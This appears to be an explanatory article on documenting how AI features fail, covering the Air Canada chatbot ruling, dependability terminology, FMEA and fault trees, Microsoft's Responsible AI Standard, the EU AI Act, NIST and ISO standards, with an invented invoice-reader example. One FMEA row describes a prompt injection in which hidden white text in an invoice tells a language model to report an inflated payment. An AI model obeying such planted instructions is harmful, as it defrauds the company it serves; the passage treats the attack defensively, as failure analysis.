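# Documenting how an AI feature fails: specifying what it does when it is wrong or unsure

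## What it means to document how an AI feature fails

Failure documentation is a written account of how a product can go wrong and what happens when it does. Engineers have written such accounts for missiles, aircraft and power plants since the middle of the twentieth century, and safety engineers now ask teams that build products on machine learning to write them too. Each account usually covers one *feature*, a capability that a user or another system relies on, such as answering questions about refunds or reading the amount from an invoice. For each way the feature can fail, the team writes a *failure record* that lists the trigger, the effect, how anyone would notice, what the system then does, how long recovery takes and who owns the problem.

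*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why those lines matter. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36, applied for the refund on 17 November, and was still emailing the airline in February. On 8 February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

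Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know which part of a website is accurate. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

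The sum is small, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. But the test Rivers applied was whether the company had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. An airline that had written down how its chatbot could misstate a fare rule, and how staff would catch it, would have had some evidence of care to offer. The decision mentions none. A record for this failure might have looked like this (the entries are illustrative):

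| Line of the record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer asks about a refund rule, and the chatbot's answer differs from the policy page |
| Effect | The customer buys a full-price ticket, expecting a refund that the airline will refuse |
| Detection | Staff compare the chatbot's refund answers with the policy pages every week and after each policy change |
| Response | The chatbot shows the policy text itself or passes the customer to an agent |
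| Recovery time | One working day to correct the answer; 30 days to find and repay customers who relied on it |
| Owner | The manager responsible for refund policy |

The detection line would have mattered most, because a weekly comparison with the policy page would have caught the chatbot's mistake whatever its source. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the 90-day rule may have come from a language model or from an employee who typed it in. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, class the incident as the failure of a technical component, alongside wrong predictions and unsupported text. The customer found the mistake, and the airline admitted it 89 days after the first booking.

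### The terms in a failure record

A *failure mode* is one way a feature can fail to serve its purpose. The US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines it as "the manner by which a failure is observed". Applying this definition to AI features helps writers describe behavior a tester can look for, such as "states a refund rule that the policy does not contain", instead of guessing at a cause, such as "the model did not understand the policy".

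The *effect* is what the failure causes. The standard covers effects on the part, the next level up and the whole system. For the chatbot, these were a false sentence, then a purchase the customer would not otherwise have made, and finally a refused refund and a lawsuit. *Detection* is how a person or a program discovers the failure, and the *response* is what the system then does.

*Recovery* needs more care than the other terms. In dependable computing, it means the return from incorrect to correct service, which covers most of what matters when a machine has stopped. But when a feature gives advice or moves money, the effects of its mistakes remain after it is repaired. Updating the chatbot would have protected the next customer but would not have helped Moffatt. A record for such a feature therefore needs two recovery times, one for repairing the feature and one for finding and undoing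 the mistakes it made before the repair.

### An invented example: the invoice reader

Moffatt's case is a single failure and doesn't show how often such failures happen, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company uses a feature that reads the amount due from each supplier's invoice and sends it to the payments system. The feature handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 2% of the amounts, or 200, wrong. A wrong payment costs the company $400 on average, counting lost money, late fees and staff time. Having a person check an amount against the original invoice costs $4.

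If nobody checks the invoices, the errors cost $80,000 a month. If people check every invoice and catch every error, the checks cost $40,000. If the company knew which 200 invoices were wrong and checked only those, it would spend $800. No real feature can identify its own mistakes that exactly, but a good signal of doubt could save part of the $39,200 difference.

### Fault, error and failure

A failure record becomes muddled if its author uses "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, as people do in conversation. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the three words separate meanings that many engineers still use. A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or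 hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose a German supplier writes one thousand two hundred and fifty as 1.250,00, and the data that trained the invoice reader contained few invoices in that style. The gap in the training data is the fault, and it lies dormant until the German invoice arrives. The reader then stores the amount as 1.25, which is an error. The feature fails when it passes 1.25 to the payments system. If a built-in comparison with the purchase order stops the number first, the error never becomes a failure, and the company bears the expense of checking the invoice rather than that of a wrong payment.

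Avižienis and colleagues describe how the chain also crosses component boundaries, with one component's failure becoming an external fault for the next. For the payments team, the invoice reader's failure is bad input. A record should therefore specify where the feature ends, or each team may assume that the other is checking.

Two parts of this scheme are hard to apply to systems that learn from data. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it. In a neural network, the same numerical weights that produced the wrong reading of the German invoice also produced correct readings of thousands of others, and engineers can usually only hypothesize that the fault lies in the training data. This is a good reason to organize the record by observable failures and treat their causes as provisional.

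The other difficulty is defining "correct". Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a service can comply with its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Learned features are especially prone to this. If nobody wrote down whether "amount" includes tax, the reader may return the pre-tax figure every time, as it learned to do from its training examples, and the company will underpay every supplier who charges tax.

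### Right or wrong, confident or unsure

Many learned features can attach a number to each output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The team picks a cut-off and treats anything below it as unsure. Each output is then right or wrong, and the feature is either confident or unsure about it. With the invoice reader's prices, and assuming that the human check always finds the true amount, the four cases cost the following:

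| | Feature is confident | Feature is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount is right** | The company pays correctly: $0 | A person checks and confirms: $4 |
| **Amount is wrong** | The company pays the wrong sum: $400 | A person checks and corrects: $4 |

A feature that is right and confident is doing its job. A probabilistic feature that is right but unsure has not necessarily failed, although this case resembles what dependability engineers call a false alarm, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as a failure of the detecting mechanism. Suppose the invoice reader reports 70% confidence on each of 100 invoices and its confidence estimates are accurate. About 70 of the amounts will be right. Checking all 100 costs $400 and prevents about 30 wrong payments, worth $12,000. The 70 or so unnecessary checks don't mean the feature is broken, because the 30 useful ones can't be made without them.

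When the feature is wrong but unsure, its uncertainty serves as a warning, and the team can specify what happens in response. Pan and colleagues argue that when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support, and declines to answer or passes the case to a person, engineers should count that as reliable behaviour. A plain accuracy score gives no credit for either response.

The remaining case is a feature that is wrong and confident. This can lead to a *silent failure*, a wrong output that neither the system nor the user detects at the time. In older literature the phrase can have a different meaning. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call the case here an "unsignaled failure". Users do catch some confident mistakes. For example, a clerk who sees a stationery bill for two million dollars will stop it. The mistake in Moffatt's case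 went unnoticed because the answer was plausible and came from the airline's own website.

Silent failures are the hardest to specify for, because most lines of a failure record depend on something detecting the failure. The response starts at detection, and recovery time is measured from then. In a silent failure, the feature's own measure of doubt has missed the problem, so detection has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison with the purchase order, a person rereading a random sample of paid invoices, or a supplier's complaint. Silent failures are also hard to count, because the invoice reader's log records them as ordinary successful payments. The company may know from a test that about 200 amounts a month are wrong, but it can't tell from the log how many of them went through with high confidence. It can estimate that number only by having people recheck confident outputs.

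How long a failure lasts is the easiest part for a team to write down. Under Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* for the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts were to treat a failure that normal maintenance detected and repaired as lasting 48 hours, and a failure that no monitor could detect as lasting the whole maintenance period. Likewise, if a quarterly audit is the only outside check on the invoice reader, a silent failure can last three months, and the record should give that figure. The Department of Defense added that when a failure is undetectable, the analyst must also work out what a second failure on top of it would do. For the invoice reader, this might be an outage of the purchase-order check.

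### Where the methods come from

The practice draws on three older bodies of work, each of which began with a different problem.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upward from each part or function to the effects of its failure. Engineers usually trace it to a US military procedure of 1949, MIL-P-1629, although Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation that devised it. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave the Apollo programme guidelines for identifying the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and crew safety problems. The 1980 military standard, which replaced standards from 1974 and 1977, called for contractors to judge what each failure would do to the mission, to people and to maintenance, early enough to change the design. It states that it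 "does not apply to software".

A *fault tree* starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the Minuteman missile, the event was a launch that nobody had properly ordered. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the technique in a safety study of the missile's launch control system dated 15 September 1962, and Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with developing it. Boeing then planned an analysis of the whole weapon system to calculate the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, find the failures that contributed too much to them, and recommend corrections. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* later extended the method to aircraft.

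*Graceful degradation* means designing a system to keep its most important functions when something fails, even if it loses other functions or some quality. The idea grew out of computers that could not be allowed to stop. In *D825*, Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962) described a Burroughs machine for military command and control. They rejected a single computer because the failure of any part would disable the whole, and they required every critical element to have an alternate. The US air traffic control system also had to operate around the clock. *An application-oriented multiprocessing system* (Keeley, 1967) explained how IBM's 9020 identified a malfunctioning unit and moved it into a separate maintenance subsystem.

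In Herlihy and Wing's (1991) method, a team writes a preferred specification for a program, along with weaker ones that apply when conditions prevent the program from meeting it. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, give the practical rule of shedding non-critical features to preserve critical ones. To apply this rule to an AI feature, a team has to decide in advance what the feature may stop doing.

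The people who built these methods could generally assume that each part had a specification and a measurable failure rate. Under Boeing's ground rules for Minuteman, analysts were to assume random failures, take failure rates from existing documents, and start from a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". The Department of Defense preferred reliability data from tests on the specific equipment under identical conditions of use.

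The invoice reader meets those assumptions only in part. Its 2% rate was measured, but only for a particular mix of invoices, which engineers call the *operational profile*. If the company takes on a hundred German suppliers next month, the rate may rise even though nothing has broken. The mistakes are also not random, since the system may misread the same layout every time. A second copy of the same model, installed as a backup, is likely to misread it too.

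Boeing's engineers had a similar problem when they tried to include human performance in fault trees. Boeing admitted that developing the numbers was "a slow and sometimes painful process". Pan and colleagues think that the older methods remain usable for AI, provided that a reliability claim states what counts as failure, which operating conditions it covers, and what evidence supports it. They add that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. Meeting these requirements takes more work than maintaining a table of part failure rates, and that work falls to whoever keeps the records up to date.

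### Why write the behaviour down before release

Teams should document failures before release partly because fixing them later can cost more, although some failures will only come to light once the feature is in use. Before release, the invoice team can still add a purchase-order check, or hold large payments for two days, by changing the design. Afterwards, it may have to renegotiate with a payments provider and retrain staff. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) observe in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that people often recognise harms from machine learning only after they have happened, when mitigation is harder and more expensive.

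Military experience supports this. In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense conceded that the greatest criticism of the analysis had been its "limited use in improving designs", and blamed analysts who worked too late and in isolation from the designers. A failure record that a compliance officer writes in the week before launch has both defects and will probably change very little.

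Documenting failures early also lets a team test its promises about recovery. Suppose the invoice team promises to correct wrong payments within one day. Before release, it can plant a misread layout among test invoices and measure how long it takes to find every affected payment. If that takes three days, the team must either improve the process or promise a longer turnaround, and it can do so before any supplier has lost money.

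The documentation should also name an owner, who is responsible for acting on the failure. The Department of Defense required someone to formally settle every action the analysis recommended, either by carrying it out or by documenting the reason for doing nothing. Air Canada had a representative who could note that the chatbot needed an update, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision gives no sign that anyone at the airline was responsible for deciding whether to honour what the chatbot had promised. For the invoice reader, the owner should be a named person with the authority to switch off automatic payments.

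## Who requires failure documentation and what it must contain

Most rules that call for failure documentation are voluntary, and one of the most specific was a company's own. In June 2022, Microsoft released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook for its product teams (Microsoft, 2022). Goal RS2 of the Standard dealt with failures and applied to every AI system the company built. Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, but version 2 is still worth reading closely because it required teams to document how long their remedies would take, which most of the laws and standards discussed below do not.

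### What Goal RS2 asked for

Under Goal RS2, Microsoft wanted systems "designed to minimize the time to remediation of predictable or known failures". It set four requirements.

The first, RS2.1, was to define the predictable failures of the whole system, including false positives and false negatives, and to work out how they would affect people in each intended use. Suppose the invoice reader flags low-confidence amounts. A false positive is a correct amount that it flags, which costs $4 to check, and a false negative is a wrong amount that it lets through, which costs $400. One false negative costs as much as 100 needless checks, so the team should accept many false positives. The same error needs a separate entry for each use because its effects can differ. If the finance department also uses the amounts to forecast monthly spending, a misread stationery bill barely changes the forecast,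 and checking it may waste money.

In a case study in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that the model sometimes added children to scenes when the user had not asked for them. The team adjusted the safety system's sensitivity threshold, knowing this would block some harmless pictures, because they judged a missed case to be much worse.

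RS2.2 covered each predictable failure likely to harm someone. Where possible, the team had to design the system to prevent the failure, describe that design, and either estimate the time needed to resolve the failure or state that the design prevented it. Otherwise, it had to build a fallback and document the time needed "to invoke and use" it. The team also had to train the people overseeing the system to resolve the failure.

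Two of Microsoft's later products illustrate the difference between prevention and fallback. The developers of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, worried that a user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. To prevent this kind of failure, they designed the product to ask follow-up questions before it answers. The sales and support agent on Microsoft's website can transfer a customer to a human, which is a fallback for when the automated conversation has gone wrong.

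RS2.3 dealt with failures that nobody had predicted. A team cannot list these, but it can say how quickly it could retreat from them. Microsoft asked for four things:

- a rollback plan, with the time needed to return the entire system to an earlier version everywhere it runs;
- a way of turning individual features off, with the time that takes;
- a process for updating each model, with the time until every copy has the update;
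- a description of how customers, partners and users would hear about changes and newly understood failures.

The longer the team takes to switch off the invoice reader, the more its errors cost. The reader handles about 500 invoices per eight-hour working day, so if the team needs four hours to turn it off, it processes another 250 in the meantime. At the usual 2% error rate, five of them are wrong, at a cost of $2,000. If the new failure has pushed the error rate to 20%, 50 are wrong and the delay costs $20,000. The team can use this calculation to decide whether a faster switch is worth building.

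Problems surface after release often enough to justify the effort. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. Many of these cases were harmless, and the company classed 28% as "not a vulnerability", but staff had to investigate them to find that out.

The last requirement, RS2.4, was training and documentation for system owners, developers, customer support and anyone else who managed the system. At Air Canada, these people would have included the representative who answered Moffatt's emails.

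Microsoft also recommended failure mode and effects analysis as a way of meeting RS2.1, though teams could use another method. The best-known military standard for the technique had excluded software, but Microsoft now suggested the technique as a starting point for AI products.

RS2 covered only part of a failure record. Goal RS3 covered detection by requiring teams to list their monitoring methods, the events they would watch and how often someone would review them. Goal A5 covered ownership by requiring teams to identify who was responsible for overseeing and troubleshooting the system. Goal RS1 covered acceptable error rates. RS2 required times but set no maximum, so a team could comply even if it listed three weeks for a rollback.

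### What replaced it

Microsoft rebuilt the Standard over the year to mid-2026, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds and treats models, platform services and applications separately. The Deployer Chapter is new and covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft provides to its employees or customers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios. These include agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and emotionally sensitive conversations.

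It is hard to tell from outside whether the duties in RS2 survived, because Microsoft's announcement and transparency report summarise the new Standard instead of listing its requirements. According to the summary of the Deployer Chapter, teams must have a way to override or halt the system, train the people who supervise it, monitor it after launch and document an incident response plan. These duties resemble parts of RS2.2 and RS2.3. The summary doesn't include a duty to state how long a halt would take or how long a fallback would take to start, though the full text may contain both. On this evidence, anyone citing a published Microsoft requirement for timed fallbacks can only cite the old version.

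The company reports that it carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. It also conducted more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or other systems with similar autonomy. These figures don't show whether the reviews improve failure planning. Judging that would require knowing how often a reviewer sent a plan back or stopped a release.

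### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it is much narrower than Microsoft's rule. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that only systems the Act classifies as high-risk have to meet Article 15. The same is true of Articles 9 and 13. A system is high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. An invoice reader meets neither condition, and an airline chatbot that answers questions about fares normally wouldn't either.

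Article 9 requires a risk management system. In the wording published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider, usually the developer, must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of data from monitoring after release, and adopt targeted measures. Because Article 9 covers harm to people rather than every way a feature can fail to do its job, a provider can satisfy it without recording a failure that only costs a business customer money.

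Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The text of *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the instructions for use should include known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. This nearly gives deployers the trigger and effect lines of a failure record, which matters because the deployer is often the one who has to notice the failure.

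The European Commission's *Article 15* comes nearest to requiring a fallback. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. Providers can make a system robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they are free to meet the duty another way. The article does not require them to state how long a backup takes to start. Its one firm documentation duty is to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Article 14 separately requires a means of stopping the system, but it doesn't specify a time either.

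None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets their start dates at 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that releases an applicant-screening tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting Article 9.

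The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A provider can presume that it complies with part of the Act if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally adopted for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, lists one such standard so far, on quality management. Until the EU adopts the others, providers have to decide for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means in their documentation.

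### NIST's voluntary framework

In the United States, the usual reference is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The framework is voluntary. It lists outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Microsoft organises its programme around these functions.

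Two entries deal directly with failure. Under MEASURE 2.6, an organisation shows that a system is safe to deploy and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The invoice reader's knowledge limits would be the layouts, languages and currencies on which the team has evidence that it works. The team would have to show what happens when, for example, a handwritten invoice in Thai arrives. This is more useful for a learned system than a general demand for reliability, because it directs testers to the inputs for which the measured error rate is least informative. The entry also calls for safety metrics that reflect response times to failures, but it gives no recommended times.

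MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that this is their responsibility. Microsoft's switch-off requirement is similar, but it requires a stated time instead of an assigned person. A good record includes both, since being able to switch a system off within five minutes is little use if nobody knows who is allowed to do it.

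### Cars and medical devices

Two industries had to document dangerous failures long before they adopted machine learning, and their standards go deeper than the general frameworks.

For cars, the relevant standard is ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Learned features typically fail in this way. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug.

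Engineers following ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. They look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for vehicle components that use AI. Both documents are voluntary, but a regulator or a carmaker's contract can make compliance a condition of sale.

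Medical device manufacturers use ISO 14971 (2019). They trace each hazard through a foreseeable sequence of events to a hazardous situation and then to harm, and estimate how severe and how probable the harm is. If they cannot estimate the probability, they must still list the possible consequences and use them in deciding what to do. This rule suits machine learning systems, whose failure rates on unusual inputs are often unknown, because it stops a team from skipping a hazard when they can't estimate its probability.

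The manufacturer then controls the risk in a fixed order of preference. It makes the design inherently safer if it can, adds protective measures if it cannot, and relies on warnings and training last. It must verify both that each control is in place and that it works, and consider whether the control creates new risks. For example, a rule that sends every doubtful scan to a radiologist might delay urgent cases.

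In the United States, device manufacturers must follow the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality system regulation, which since February 2026 has incorporated the international quality standard ISO 13485, including its requirement for risk management. ISO 14971 is the recognised way to manage risk, but the FDA does not mandate it. The FDA's guidance on AI makes non-binding recommendations. Its guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can have specified changes to a model authorised in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, the tests the changed model must pass and the risks the change could bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that meet it without a new submission. This guidance focuses on the evidence that should support an update, unlike Microsoft's RS2.3, which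 dealt with how quickly a team could update a model.

### Which lines of the record each one demands

The table compares these requirements with the six lines of a failure record. Microsoft's column draws on several goals of version 2, and the EU column draws on several articles.

| Line of the record | Microsoft v2 (company rule, superseded) | EU AI Act (law, high-risk duties from December 2027) | NIST (voluntary) | ISO 21448, cars (voluntary unless imposed) | ISO 14971 with FDA rules, medical devices (part law) |
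|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Yes, for predictable failures | Yes, for circumstances that create risk | Partly, through knowledge limits | Yes, as triggering conditions | Yes, as a sequence of events |
| **Effect** | Yes, for each intended use | Only on health, safety and rights | Yes | Only physical harm | Yes, with severity and probability |
| **Detection** | Yes, through monitoring plans | Monitoring in general, not for each failure | Monitoring in general | Monitoring in general | Monitoring in general |
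| **Response** | Yes: prevention or a fallback | Measures required; backup optional | Yes: fail safely, disengage | Yes: redesign or restriction | Yes, in order of preference |
| **Recovery time** | Yes, but with no maximum | No | Response times as a metric, with no figures | No | No |
| **Owner** | Yes | The provider; deployers assign oversight | Yes | Yes, through safety management | Yes |

These rules cover the effect line well, at least for serious harm, but they cover detection much less well. A team can usually satisfy them with a general monitoring plan that doesn't say how anyone would notice a particular failure, so silent failures are poorly covered.

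Only Microsoft's old rule clearly calls for recovery times, and those cover only the system. None of the five has a line for the second recovery time, the time needed to find and undo earlier mistakes, so teams should add it themselves.

### Whether teams write it down

Public evidence on compliance is discouraging but indirect. Failure records are usually internal, so researchers have studied documents that companies and developers publish.

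The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), analysed 32,111 *model cards* on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it works and where it falls short. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the emptiest, and fewer than one card in five had a completed limitations section. Many of these models are hobby projects that no business depends on, so the figure probably overstates neglect in commercial products. Still, developers seldom describe how a model fails, because finding out takes extra work and the results make the model look worse.

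Even companies with large budgets disclose little about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), covered 30 prominent AI agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety testing, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. A business that adopts one of these agents, which can send emails, change files and spend money, therefore often has to write its own failure records with little help from the supplier.

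*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), gave 13 developers of large general-purpose models a score out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the drop may reflect tougher questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, so it does not show that each developer became more secretive. The index covers much more than failures, but the companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and with what effects. A team needs that information to judge which failures are frequent.

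Teams may keep internal failure records that they don't publish, and interviews give slightly better evidence of what they do. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, product managers and other practitioners about Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a free design manual with a chapter on errors and graceful failure. The practitioners used it to solve design problems, teach colleagues, communicate across teams and write their own companies' guidance. Many wanted more help earlier, when a team is still deciding what problem to solve and whether AI suits it. This is a sensible complaint, because a failure record can improve a feature that someone has already decided to build but comes too late to help decide whether to build it. The study covered people who already used the guidebook, so it cannot show how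 many teams ignore such advice, or whether those who follow it ship products that fail less.

### The paperwork objection

More requirements may only produce more documents. A team can answer vague terms such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" with a paragraph of reassurance. A product manager with a launch date can copy last year's text, and a reviewer with dozens of files to read can approve it, without either learning anything about the product. The US military's experience suggests that this happens even when lives are at stake, since specialists there often completed failure analyses too late to influence the design. Worse, managers may see a complete-looking file and assume that somebody has dealt with the risk.

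The objection is strong against fields that nobody can prove wrong, such as "Staff will review doubtful invoices promptly", but weaker against a field with a number in it. Suppose the invoice team writes that if the reader fails, clerks will check every amount by hand, starting within an hour. If each check takes six minutes, 500 invoices a day will require 50 hours of work daily, or seven clerks. If the company can spare only three, they will check 240 invoices a day, and 1,300 will be waiting after a five-day week. A reviewer can calculate this backlog before anyone rehearses the switch to manual checking.

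Several existing rules contain fields of this kind. Microsoft's version 2 required teams to evaluate whether overseers could do their jobs "in realistic conditions of system use", and to set the criteria for success before release. ISO 14971 requires evidence that each risk control works. In both cases a reviewer can ask for the test result, which a team that ran no test cannot provide.

Including numbers only partly resolves the objection. A team can set maximum times so long that it cannot miss them, so someone other than the author should set the limits. Timing also tests only the listed failures. If nobody listed the confusion over tax, every time in the file could be accurate and the underpayments would still continue.

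## Listing and ranking the ways a feature can fail

The invoice team would add the confusion over tax to its file only if somebody thought of it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) makes that more likely, because the team goes through the feature one function at a time and asks the same questions about each. The method is good at producing a first list of failures but much worse at ranking them, and two competent teams that analyse the same process can produce very different lists.

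### Four rows for the invoice reader

Rismani and colleagues describe FMEA as seven steps:

1. List the feature's functions. The invoice reader must find the amount due, match the invoice to a supplier's account and pass both to the payments system.
2. List the ways each function can go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Write down the effect of each failure mode and score its *severity* from 1 to 10.
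4. Write down the probable cause and score its *occurrence*, or how often it happens, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the controls already in place and score *detection* from 1 to 10, where a high score means that the failure is hard to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN).
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to reverse. A 10 should mean that a failure is least likely to be detected, but Rismani and colleagues' summary uses it for the failure most likely to be detected. Barsalou (2022) makes the same mistake in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, although his worked examples use the scale correctly. A team that reverses the scale will rank its silent failures too low, so the worksheet should show what 1 and 10 mean at the top of the column.

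Carmakers now add steps at the start and end of the procedure. In VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry's quality centre, the team first sets the boundaries of the analysis and picks a *baseline FMEA*, which holds the company's lessons from earlier products. At the end, it reports what it changed and whether the changes worked. If the team analysing the invoice reader leaves the payments system outside the boundaries, it may never ask what happens when the same bill arrives twice.

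The table fills in four rows, with invented scores. It assumes that the reader runs on a language model.

| Failure mode | Effect | Probable cause | Current control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the wrong amount | The company pays too much or too little | A layout or number format that was rare in the training data | None before payment; some suppliers complain afterwards | 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 |
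| Returns no amount | The invoice waits, and the supplier may charge a late fee | A faint scan or a locked file | A clerk looks through unpaid invoices once a week | 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 |
| Reads the right amount but picks the wrong supplier | A business that is owed nothing gets the money | Two suppliers with similar names | Staff compare accounts with suppliers' statements each month | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 |
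| Obeys an instruction hidden in the invoice | The company pays a dishonest sender far more than it owes | The model receives the sender's text together with the company's instructions | A manager looks over the largest payments before they go out | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |

The last failure is specific to language models. A dishonest supplier could add a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the model to report the amount due as $120,000. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) traces this weakness to applications that simply join outside text to their own prompts, which lets an attacker override the intended behaviour. Older invoice software that looked for a number in a fixed position could not fail this way, so a team that started from that software's FMEA and only updated the scores would miss this failure.

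### Why two rows score 90

The RPN ranks missing amounts and hidden instructions equally, at 90, although in this example a missing amount that nobody notices in time costs the company about $20 and a hidden instruction that works costs it $120,000. There are 21 combinations of scores that multiply to 90. They include 1 × 9 × 10, a trivial fault that happens constantly and that no check catches, and 10 × 9 × 1, a life-threatening fault that is just as frequent but that a check almost always catches.

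Bowles explained the underlying problem in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes problems with multiplying severity, occurrence and detection scores to get an RPN. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can ever appear as an RPN, and the largest after 1,000 is 900. The effect of raising one score also depends on the other two. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If they are 3 and 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, although that change may be the difference between an injury and a death.

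A team that has error counts and costs can multiply those instead, because 200 errors really are twice as many as 100. The next table shows the results for the four rows.

| Failure mode | RPN | Failures that get past the checks | Cost of each | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 320 | 200 a month | $400 | $80,000 |
| Hidden instruction | 90 | 1 every two years | $120,000 | $5,000 |
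| Wrong supplier | 126 | 1 a month | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| No amount | 90 | 25 a month | $20 | $500 |

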